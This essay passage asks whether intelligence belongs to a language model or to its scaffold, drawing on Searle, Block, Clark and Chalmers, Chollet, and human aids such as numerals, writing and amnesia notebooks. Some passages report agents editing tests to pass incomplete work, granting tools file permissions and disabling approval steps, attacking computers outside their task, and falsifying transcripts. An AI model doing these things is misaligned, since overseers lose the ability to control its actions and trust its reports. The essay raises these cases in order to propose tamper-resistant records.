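AI may even be able to automate AI research by compensating for its weaknesses. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that when AI first matches people at this research, it will think faster and run in more copies, but generalize less well and need more data to learn. On this view, the remaining weaknesses would slow progress without stopping it. They should be most visible in work where extra copies and speed don't help much, such as negotiating with one supplier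 who answers twice a week.

### What would count as evidence

A skeptic can always say that a system with a perfect score still has a deficit. But no test could reveal a deficit that never causes a failure, makes learning less efficient or limits where a skill can be used. To make an empirical claim, the skeptic must predict where the system will fail next. ARC Prize did this when it predicted that people would keep their lead in action efficiency. The prediction was wrong, but it made the result more informative.

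The best evidence for a core deficit would be failures that recur across several new task formats. Researchers could design several sets of tasks in secret, have people try them, and then run the newest models with a general scaffold that nobody adjusts afterwards. If the models failed each new set at first, caught up only after developers had built training material for it, and then failed the next one just as badly, the weakness would have persisted despite the training. If the gap between models and people on first attempts shrank with each new set, that would count against a general deficit, even if the gap never reached zero. Models from Opus 4.6 to Astra closed the gap on ARC-AGI-3 in six months, but researchers need the first scores on its successor to distinguish generalization from practice.

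Developers could test sample efficiency by recording how many expert examples a model needs to learn each new skill. If a model that can already do ten kinds of office work needs as many examples for the eleventh as it did for the first, training is adding skills without making it a better learner. If the number falls steeply, broad training is repairing the deficit that Patel describes, however much data the earlier training required.

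A useful test of reliability compares errors that developers have fixed with similar ones they haven't seen. Kelly and colleagues kept 108 of their 136 question families private, so a developer who trains on the public questions can't just learn the answers to the private ones. In the shop, the equivalent test is whether a model that has learned about crates and cylinders records the deposit correctly the first time a supplier sends returnable pallets.

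## Does intelligence belong to the model or to the whole system?

Suppose the shop's system records the pallet deposit correctly the first time. The model read the invoice, but it also had a notes file, a checking program and an engineer's instructions, and any of these may explain the success. Before we call the result evidence of the model's intelligence, we have to decide how much of the credit belongs to the model. Philosophers asked similar questions decades before language models, including whether a computer that follows rules understands anything and whether a person's notebook can be part of that person's mind.

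### The man in the room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read. Rules in English tell him which symbols to pass out in response to others, and he identifies the symbols by shape alone. Without knowing it, he is answering questions about a story. If the rules are good enough, people outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running the right program can't be enough for understanding, because a computer running it has nothing that the man in the room lacks.

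According to the "systems reply" to Searle's Chinese room argument, the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. On this view, the system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. People who credit a scaffolded model with abilities that the bare model lacks are making a similar argument. The analogy is loose, because the man only follows rules, whereas a language model supplies most of the knowledge in its system.

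Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The system would then contain nothing outside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender can reply that the man now contains a second system that understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle found this implausible. He argued that the man knows the English word "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the second system has only rules for which squiggle follows which.

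Searle's answer is weaker than it looks, because a system running inside another can do things the outer one can't. For example, a computer can simulate a different machine that runs programs the computer can't run directly. So something in the man might understand even if he doesn't. But Searle rightly complained that the systems reply offers no evidence of this beyond the good answers, which don't prove it.

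Memorizing the rulebook in Searle's Chinese room is much like training a scaffold's work into a model's weights. Searle would deny that there was any understanding before or after the training, and his opponents would presumably find it in both cases. Neither side thinks the training makes a difference, so their argument gives no reason to attribute understanding to the model alone rather than to the whole system.

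### A machine with every answer stored

Good answers are weak evidence of intelligence partly because a machine could produce them unintelligently. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies all make sense. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that match the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence. The machine could talk sensibly about anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it.

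Nobody could build this machine. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 sequences of 100 words, and although most are nonsense, the sensible ones would far outnumber the atoms in the universe. Block only needs the machine to be possible in principle, because his claim is about what we mean by intelligence. He argues that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behavior.

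Block doesn't think an intelligent machine has to work as people do, and he allows for intelligent Martians with very different minds. He also doesn't think a machine's intelligence always belongs to its designers. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would be intelligent in its own right, just as people are, no matter how much their parents contributed to their intelligence.

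A language model is not Block's machine, since its weights can't hold even its own training text. But it may still repeat someone else's work when it answers a particular question. Block describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He plays brilliantly but needs no skill at chess. A weak model that forwards hard questions to a stronger one does the same.

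### Otto's notebook

The grandmasters are clearly doing the thinking in that example, but the case is harder to judge when someone uses a tool constantly while thinking. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, begin with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it in the mind takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to call only the mental rotation thinking. Under their general parity principle, we should count a process as cognitive wherever it happens if we would count it as cognitive in the head.

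Their main example concerns memory. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he carries everywhere, and then walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. They list four features that make the case convincing:

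- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
- He can get the information without difficulty.
- He accepts it automatically when he finds it.
- He consciously accepted it in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They aren't sure that the last one is necessary.

Clark and Chalmers also consider the objection that only the abilities a person can take anywhere are truly mental, and that everything else is "an add-on extra". Skeptics say much the same about scaffolds. Clark and Chalmers agree that this portable core is worth studying, but argue that what matters is whether a resource is reliably available, and that a notebook can be.

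### Connected to a mind, or part of it?

Adams and Aizawa mock this reasoning in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They ask why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and answer, "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." They call the mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy, since a close connection between two things doesn't make one part of the other. The nerves that make a muscle contract, for example, aren't part of the muscle.

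They say that whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind depends on what kind of process it carries out. They propose that cognitive processes must involve content that doesn't get its meaning from social convention, unlike a stop sign or a written address. They also point out that brains process information differently from the devices we use, though they admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

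Their proposal is awkward to apply to language models. A model is trained on words, which get their meaning from convention, and it is unclear whether the numbers inside the model have meaning of their own. If they don't, both the model and its notes fail the test, and the system contains no mind for the notes to extend.

Clark (2006), in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, replied that much of the dispute came from misunderstanding. *Notes on Clark's Review 4* (2010) quotes Clark as saying that coupling is often best seen as a way to establish ownership. The two halves of the brain, for example, count as parts of one system partly because each constantly affects the other. *Notes on Clark's Review 4* objects that a system can own a part whether that part is a cognitive process or only a tool. A defender of the extended mind can also point out that parts need not have every property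 of the whole, since a person can know where the museum is even though no single neuron does.

In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Maher deny that the main argument for extended minds commits the fallacy, but they want a stricter condition than close coupling. They argue that the whole system must take responsibility for what its words and symbols mean.

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, prefers the view that thinking is "embedded", meaning that it depends heavily on its surroundings but still happens in the person. Someone whose friend is the only other person in the room can find them with a quick look for signs of life, without a detailed mental picture of everything there. The room makes the task easier without becoming part of the mind. Rupert also points out that a historian has to know about the German economy of the 1920s to understand Germany's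 invasion of Poland, but that economy was not part of the invasion. If the embedded and extended views explain the facts equally well, he would keep the one that changes less of what we already believe.

This choice matters little to an engineer, because the same software should get the same score whether we call the scaffold part of an agent's mind or an aid to the model's thinking. Otto's conditions are still useful because they separate parts of a scaffold that work very differently.

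### Four parts of a scaffold

The table applies the conditions to four common parts. A vector database is the usual store for retrieval. Nobody knows whether a model consciously accepts anything, so the last column shows only whether the model put the information there itself.

| Part | Used when relevant? | Easy to get at? | Accepted automatically? | Put there by the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
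| Vector database of company documents | If the scaffold searches every time | Not always, because a search can miss the right passage | Usually | No |
| Notes file that the model writes | Yes, if the scaffold loads it each session | Yes | Usually, but models sometimes disregard their notes | Yes |
| Proof checker | Yes, in formal mathematics | Yes | Yes | No, it stores no information for the model |
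| Second model that reviews drafts | If the scaffold calls it | Yes | It shouldn't be | No |

The notes file is most like Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto whose notebook gives the wrong street, and they say the two men have different beliefs although their brains are the same. Two shops could run the same model with different notes about deposits. If these agents believe anything about deposits, their beliefs must depend on the notes, because the weights are identical. Unlike Otto's brain, the weights also serve many other users at the same time. So even if the notes count as beliefs, they belong to one shop's agent and not to the model.

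A proof checker stores no beliefs, so the parity principle suits it better than Otto's conditions. A mathematician who checked every line in her head would be reasoning, so by that principle the checker's work is part of the system's reasoning. But the checker is valuable because it doesn't share the model's mistakes, and it would check any person's proof in the same way. Rupert's description of an outside aid that the thinker relies on seems to fit the checker more naturally.

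Clark and Chalmers allow that another person, such as a secretary or an accountant, could hold some of someone's beliefs if that person trusted and relied on them enough. A reviewing model doesn't qualify. Its role is to disagree, and the first model should weigh its objections, so it is more like a colleague. A second model that only supplies the answers is more like Block's grandmasters.

### Skill that someone else paid for

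Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* assigns credit for a skill according to how the system acquired it. Developers can produce almost any level of skill at a particular task by building their own knowledge into the program or by giving it an enormous amount of practice, so Chollet doesn't treat skill alone as intelligence.

In simplified form, his measure scores each task that a system has learned to do by the ratio:

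generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Difficulty increases the more the final task differs from what the system practiced. Prior knowledge is the part of the solution the system already contained, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. Suppose two systems master the same game, with a difficulty of 0.6. One had 0.1 of prior knowledge and 0.2 of experience, so it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The other had most of the strategy written into its scaffold, giving it 0.9 of prior knowledge and 0.1 of experience, so it scores 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.6. These numbers are invented, and nobody can calculate the real quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them by the lengths of the shortest possible programs.

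The ratio can apply to a model alone or to a model with its scaffold, as long as we treat the scaffold's contents consistently. If we count the scaffold as part of the system, whatever its designer wrote into it adds to the system's prior knowledge. If we leave it out, the scaffold is outside help, and a score achieved with it is not the model's own.

Chollet and Block would disagree about some cases. A model trained on thousands of simulated months of bookkeeping may now apply general methods to each invoice. By Block's standard, the skill could well be the model's own, because Block judges a system by how it produces its answers. Chollet would still consider the skill weak evidence of intelligence, because the model needed so much practice to acquire it.

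### Three kinds of scaffold

Credit is easiest to assign when a scaffold is written for a single game. If it contains the rules, a map and a good opening strategy, the designer has already worked out much of what a new player would have to. The model still deserves some credit if other models fail with the same help. Real cases are less clear. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, cite a test in which GPT-4o solved 21.5% of CORE-Bench's hard tasks with the benchmark developers' own scaffold and 6.7% with AutoGPT, a general one. Some of that gap may come from the developers' knowledge of the benchmark, but AutoGPT may also have been a poor scaffold.

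A general-purpose scaffold deserves much less credit for any particular skill. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC Prize's private games when its scaffold preserved its reasoning, but that scaffold contained nothing about the games. Any information the system had about a game's rules must have come from the model's training or from playing. The scaffold was still necessary for the higher score, much as a mathematician may need paper for a long calculation.

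If a model writes its own scaffold, the knowledge in the scaffold is the model's own, so Chollet's objection that the skill comes from a designer mostly disappears. This holds only if the model worked out the scaffold without a person's hints or a stronger model's help. *AI4AI at Test-Time* showed how much a stronger model can add. The model's attempts at writing the scaffold also count as experience, so a scaffold that took 10,000 attempts is less impressive than one that took ten.

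A model can also raise its score without improving. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, gives a new tool permission to change files, and then turns off the approval step for that tool. Each edit might look minor, but together they make the agent less reliable and more powerful. So anyone who credits a model for a scaffold it wrote should judge the results with a test the model can't change.

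### Swapping the parts

Engineers can test whether an ability belongs to the model or the scaffold by changing one at a time. If they keep the scaffold, put in a weaker model, and the score hardly falls, the stronger model's extra ability wasn't needed, and either the scaffold accounts for most of the score or the task is easy. They can also keep the model and change the scaffold, ideally trying several that other people built. An ability that appears in all of them is more plausibly the model's than one that appears in only one.

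Neither swap gives a clean percentage. Consider these invented scores:

| | Simple scaffold | Elaborate scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 10 | 20 |
| Stronger model | 30 | 90 |

The elaborate scaffold adds 10 points to the weaker model and 60 to the stronger one. The stronger model adds 20 points in the simple scaffold and 70 in the elaborate one. Most of the 80-point gap between the lowest and highest scores comes from combining the stronger model with the elaborate scaffold, so any division of it between the two is only a convention. For example, averaging these figures would credit 45 points to the model and 35 to the scaffold.

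A model that has learned one scaffold's quirks may do badly in another, which can also distort the results. Ratios can mislead too when the counts are small. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile-app tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 completed six times as many in Cursor as in OpenCode, but that was six tasks (12%) against one (2%).

Moving the whole system to a new domain is the best test of whether its competence is general. When the engineer moves the shop's system to the dental practice, people should record every rule and instruction they have to add, because they supplied that part of the skill. If the system improves after a few corrections from the staff, it has learned something, and deleting its notes would show how much of that learning is stored in them.

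### Choosing the unit for the purpose

A buyer who wants to know whether the accounts will balance should test the whole system, and so should a regulator who wants to know what damage an agent could do. Gertler and colleagues cite preliminary OpenAI experiments on how often the company's models attack computers outside their assigned task. The measured rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with a production scaffold and its instructions instead of a research setup. OpenAI made the measurement itself, on a single evaluation, but it shows that a forecast based on the model alone could be far off.

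To explain why an agent generalizes well or badly, researchers usually have to study the model. The models that missed one version of an easy question on Humanity's First Exam and solved the others had no tools, so tools can't explain the inconsistency. When an agent succeeds in one private game and fails in another with the same general scaffold, the scaffold can't fully explain the difference. But when a scaffold carries out part of the reasoning, such as searching through a graph, researchers must include it to explain how the system reached the answer.

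Gertler and colleagues propose a practical way to specify which system someone has tested. They argue that a language model is not an agent by itself, because it needs at least a loop, memory and tools to keep acting. They identify the acting system as the model paired with its scaffold, so changing either one makes a different configuration. Their proposed record divides the scaffold into eight functions, including planning, memory, tools and permissions. It covers what the developer released, which parts may change, what was in place at the start and end of a run, and what changed during it.

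The record proposed by Gertler and colleagues would show who or what requested each change, which we need to know to decide whether a skill came from an engineer, another model or the agent itself. It doesn't settle whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind, or which half of a pairing is intelligent, and they don't claim that it does. An agent that can edit its scaffold might also edit the record. After the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, investigators evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them. Gertler and colleagues therefore want developers to store the record where the agent can't write to it, and to compare it with independent observations of what the system did.

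## Does human reliance on writing and tools set a precedent?

Otto depends on his notebook more than most people do, but everyone relies on writing, numerals and other people's knowledge. Optimists about scaffolding can treat this as a precedent. Human brains have changed little since writing began about 5,000 years ago, yet writing, mathematical notation and institutions such as schools have transformed what people can do. If people gained so much from outside help, perhaps a language model can too, even if the model itself doesn't improve.

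The claim about brains is sound, at least for reading. Ghuman, Fiez and Boring (2026), in *The reading brain*, point out that literacy became widespread only in the past few hundred years, so the brain circuits people use to read can't have evolved for reading. The psychologist Donald Norman, in *The Power of Representation*, calls the power of the unaided mind "highly overrated" and argues that people's real strength is inventing aids.

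An aid might only let people do more while they have it, or it might also change how they think even when they don't. The difference matters because a model with fixed weights can't change in this way, however good its tools are.

### Multiplying 73 by 27

In *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems* (1995), Zhang and Norman used multiplication to show that a calculation can draw on information in the head and on the page at once. In *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems* (1993), they had pointed out that 73 × 27 is easier to work out than LXXIII × XXVII, although the numbers are the same.

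To multiply 27 by 73 in Arabic numerals, a person works out that 7 × 73 is 511 and 2 × 73 is 146. The 2 stands for two tens, so they write the 146 one place further left, where it counts as 1,460, and add the two lines to get 1,971.

Zhang and Norman divide each small multiplication into five steps. For the 7 in 73 and the 2 in 27, which stand for 70 and 20, the steps are:

1. Find each digit's power of ten: 1 and 1.
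2. Add the powers: 2.
3. Find each digit's value: 7 and 2.
4. Multiply the values: 14.
5. Attach the power to the product: 14 × 10², or 1,400.

Steps 1, 2 and 5 depend on the positions of the digits, which a person can see. The person only has to remember what the digits mean and the multiplication table. The ancient Greeks used different letters for 3, 30 and 300, so a letter's shape gave both its value and its power of ten, and they had to do all five steps in their heads.

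In Roman numerals, too, a symbol's shape shows its size. One way to multiply LXXIII by XXVII is to take each symbol of XXVII in turn:

| LXXIII times | Result |
|---|---|
| X | DCCXXX |
| X | DCCXXX |
| V | CCCLXV |
| I | LXXIII |
| I | LXXIII |

The results contain 30 symbols. To add them, a person groups like symbols, then replaces five Is with a V, two Vs with an X, and so on. The answer is MDCCCCLXXI (1,971), in the older style that writes 4 as IIII.

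Adding the lines of a multiplication in Roman numerals is easy, but producing them is harder. Multiplying by X changes every symbol: L becomes D, X becomes C and I becomes X. With Arabic numerals, multiplying by ten only takes a zero at the end. A person also has to memorize or work out that L times V is CCL, because they can't tell from the symbols' shapes.

Norman thinks Roman numerals are better for addition. To add 306 and 238, a Roman child could push CCCVI and CCXXXVIII together, sort the symbols and simplify them to DXXXXIIII, or 544, without knowing any sums, while a child today has to memorize 45 of them. So each notation makes some tasks easier and others harder, and someone who switches notation gets faster or slower at a task without becoming more or less intelligent.

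*Learning and understanding numeral systems* notes that the reasons Arabic numerals replaced Roman ones between 1200 and 1500 are still largely unknown. We can't assume that Arabic numerals won because they were better. The Romans also had counting boards, so they didn't have to multiply in writing.

### Ten sailors and a chart

Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, studied a system of people and tools on the bridge of a US Navy ship. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe how its crew kept track of the ship's position in San Diego harbor. About every three minutes, two sailors on opposite sides of the ship sighted three landmarks and read the compass direction of each. They reported these over an intercom to a recorder, who wrote them in a log and repeated them aloud. A plotter then drew the three directions as lines on a chart, and the ship lay within the small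 triangle where they crossed. Another sailor measured the water's depth. The team had up to ten members, none of whom was aware of everything going on.

Most individual tasks were narrow. The sailors who sighted the landmarks had to recognize them, read a scale and report the number at the right moment. They didn't need trigonometry, because the plotter could find the position by drawing lines. Hutchins concludes that a person using a tool can have radically different abilities from the same person without it, and that nobody could predict a group's abilities just from knowing its members. He also argues, in a passage quoted in the *Review Symposium*, that people who look for the source of technology only inside individual minds will mistake a society's simpler tools for evidence of simpler minds.

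The ship example supports the optimists more directly than the numerals do, because the system finds the ship's position even though no single sailor does the whole job. But Hutchins also simulated groups on a computer and found that more communication was not always better.

The sailors also kept learning. When a major mechanical failure made their usual procedure impossible, they improvised a new way to divide the work, and it soon became routine.

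The psychologist Merlin Donald gave external memory a central place in human history. According to Scientific American's *Rise of the Modern Mind*, his 1991 book was the first comprehensive attempt to explain how the human mind changed over time. Donald proposed three major transitions: first to communication through gesture and imitation, then to spoken language, and finally to storing memories outside the brain, in pictures, writing and other records. Records last longer than memories, and people can copy, rearrange and examine them together. Donald thought this last transition was mainly cultural, so his account is close to the optimists' argument, but it covers such a long period that it is hard to test.

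### Literacy without school

The anthropologist Jack Goody argued that writing encouraged logic and abstract classification by letting people compare statements side by side, notice contradictions and arrange words in lists and tables.

Psychologists had found some support for such ideas. In Senegal, schoolchildren sorted pictures more flexibly than children who didn't go to school, and explained their choices better. But Scribner and Cole (1978) pointed out in *Literacy without Schooling* that school teaches much more than reading, so the comparison couldn't show which part of schooling had made the difference.

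Scribner and Cole found a way to separate literacy from schooling by studying the Vai, a people in Liberia who had invented their own script about 150 years earlier. Between 20% and 25% of Vai men could read and write it, and they learned it without schools or professional teachers. They used it for letters, business accounts, family histories and lists of the gifts that guests brought to funerals.

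Scribner and Cole gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 adults. People with more years of school did better on the general tests, but people who could read Vai script did no better than people who couldn't read, even on the sorting and reasoning tasks that literacy was supposed to help with.

The researchers then looked for skills that Vai writers practiced. They taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it to someone who had never seen it. Men who could write Vai gave much more information, in person and in a dictated letter. They almost always began by saying what sort of game it was, just as people writing letters in Vai begin by saying what the letter is about.

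Reading produced a similarly narrow benefit. Vai script has no spaces between words and doesn't mark tone, even though tone affects meaning, so readers try out strings of syllables until they make sense. Advanced readers were better than everyone else at understanding recorded sentences split into syllables, but had no advantage when the recordings were split into whole words.

These results count against Goody's claims if the claims are about how learning to write affects an individual. They are weaker evidence against claims about history, since a society might need centuries of written argument to develop formal logic. Scribner and Cole also expected broader effects where people use writing for many different purposes.

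The Vai case gives the optimists some support. The Vai script let people keep accounts and do business by letter but didn't make them better at reasoning in general, so an aid can be very useful and leave its user much as before. It also means that success with an aid in one kind of work is little reason to expect success in another. Broader gains came with school. Scribner and Cole thought this was because students get a lot of practice in treating each problem as an example of a general type. Developers who train models on many kinds of tasks hope for something similar.

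### What reading and the abacus do to their users

Although the effects on reasoning were narrow, learning to read changes the brain. Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, scanned 10 adults who couldn't read, 22 who had learned as adults and 31 who had learned in childhood. In readers, an area on the left side of the visual cortex responded more strongly to writing and slightly less to faces. Their brains also responded more strongly to speech. Most of these changes appeared even in people who had learned as adults.

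Adults who can read may differ from those who can't in many other ways, so Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned the same ten children six or seven times as they learned to read. At the start the children could read at most seven words a minute, and after a year of school they averaged 33. An area that responded specifically to words appeared in the first months of school. It had already responded weakly to pictures of tools, and it kept that response as it gained a stronger one to words. The study had no comparison group of children who stayed out of school, but it shows how quickly the change can happen.

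The change seems to be in how existing tissue responds, not in how much of it there is. *Why did humans surpass all other primates?* compared neuron counts in and around the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, and found no difference between men with at most four years of schooling and men with at least eight.

Some people who train on an abacus eventually learn to calculate without it, by picturing one and moving its beads in their heads. Michael Frank and David Barner reported in 2012 that children in India who had learned this method seemed to hold the picture in visual memory as a set of columns. A distracting verbal task disrupted their calculations less than it did those of untrained people. In a later three-year randomized trial, Barner and other colleagues found that abacus lessons improved children's arithmetic but not their general mental abilities, so the benefits,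 as with the Vai, were limited to skills close to those practiced.

This is a good reason not to compare a scaffold directly with writing. Using an aid for years usually changes the person who uses it. A language model became literate in one sense during pretraining, on text that uses all these notations, but using a tool afterwards doesn't change its weights. The abacus is more like the experiments in which developers trained a scaffold's methods into a model and then removed the scaffold.

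### Tools made by someone else

People invented their own aids, while engineers design most scaffolds for models. This difference matters less than it may seem, because hardly anyone invents a number system. A child who learns long multiplication depends on centuries of other people's work, much as a model depends on an engineer's scaffold. The difference matters more for future aids, because if models can't design good scaffolds, progress will depend on how fast people can design them. AI systems have already designed some useful ones, such as the optimized scaffold for chemistry.

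People have also had a long time to fit their aids to human minds. Norman illustrates this with a game in which two players take turns choosing digits from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Suppose one player has 8, 4 and 5, and the other has 2 and 3. Most people need a while to see that the second player must take 6. The game becomes easy if they write the digits in this square:

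| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, so the game is equivalent to tic-tac-toe, and a person can see at a glance that the first player is about to complete a diagonal. Norman adds that a computer finds the arithmetic version easier, because in tic-tac-toe it would have to calculate whether three marks lie in a straight line. A scaffold that presents work in the form its designer finds clearest may therefore suit a model badly.

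### Living with amnesia

The closest human case to a model with fixed weights is a person who can't form new memories. In 1953, when Henry Molaison was 27, a surgeon treated his severe epilepsy by removing parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Afterwards, Molaison could hold a conversation, do crosswords and remember much of his earlier life, but he forgot new people and events within minutes.

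The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand and the paper only in a mirror. Over three days he made fewer mistakes and kept his improvement from one day to the next, although he never remembered having done the task before. He was later able to do simple assembly work, such as mounting cigarette lighters on display cards, but couldn't describe the job or the place where he did it.

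Molaison could learn in a way that a deployed language model can't, because his manual skills improved with practice even though he kept no conscious memory of practicing.

Notes and other aids can help some people with amnesia live independently. In 1997, the neuropsychologist Barbara Wilson and her colleagues described JC, a law student who became severely amnesic after a brain hemorrhage at 20. Over the next ten years he built up a system of diaries, written notes, dictated recordings and a watch with alarms. The system let him live alone and work for himself repairing chairs, though he still did very badly on memory tests.

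He used his notes to keep track of what he had done, whom he had to see and what he had promised. They helped him regain control over his days but didn't restore the experience of remembering them. They also didn't enable him to become a lawyer, which would have required connecting thousands of new facts and cases. He learned his new trade after the hemorrhage, so his independence came from both his notes and his remaining ability to learn.

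JC was unusually successful. Many people with amnesia don't use a notebook reliably, partly because they forget to look in it. A scaffold can load a model's notes at the start of every session, so the model doesn't have to remember to check them. The model can also read in seconds what would take a person hours, so notes might help a model more than they helped JC.

The form of a note matters too. Norman describes an 81-year-old man who came home after a mild stroke with a list of six medicines and how often to take each. He had trouble remembering which pills to take and which he had already taken. The psychologist Ruth Day rearranged the list as a grid, with medicines down the side and times of day across the top. In her experiments, people who used the grid answered questions about the prescription more accurately. They could check a column instead of working through the whole list, so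 the better note saved them some effort without improving their memory.

People learn new things from books all the time, and models can also gain something new from text, as their use of full explanations in AHABENCH showed. Socrates therefore went too far when he doubted that writing could do more than remind readers of what they already knew.

The human precedent partly supports the optimists. External aids can greatly extend what an already capable learner can do, often without improving the learner's brain. But sailors, Vai letter writers and even amnesic patients kept learning while they used their aids, so their success can't show whether aids could replace learning.
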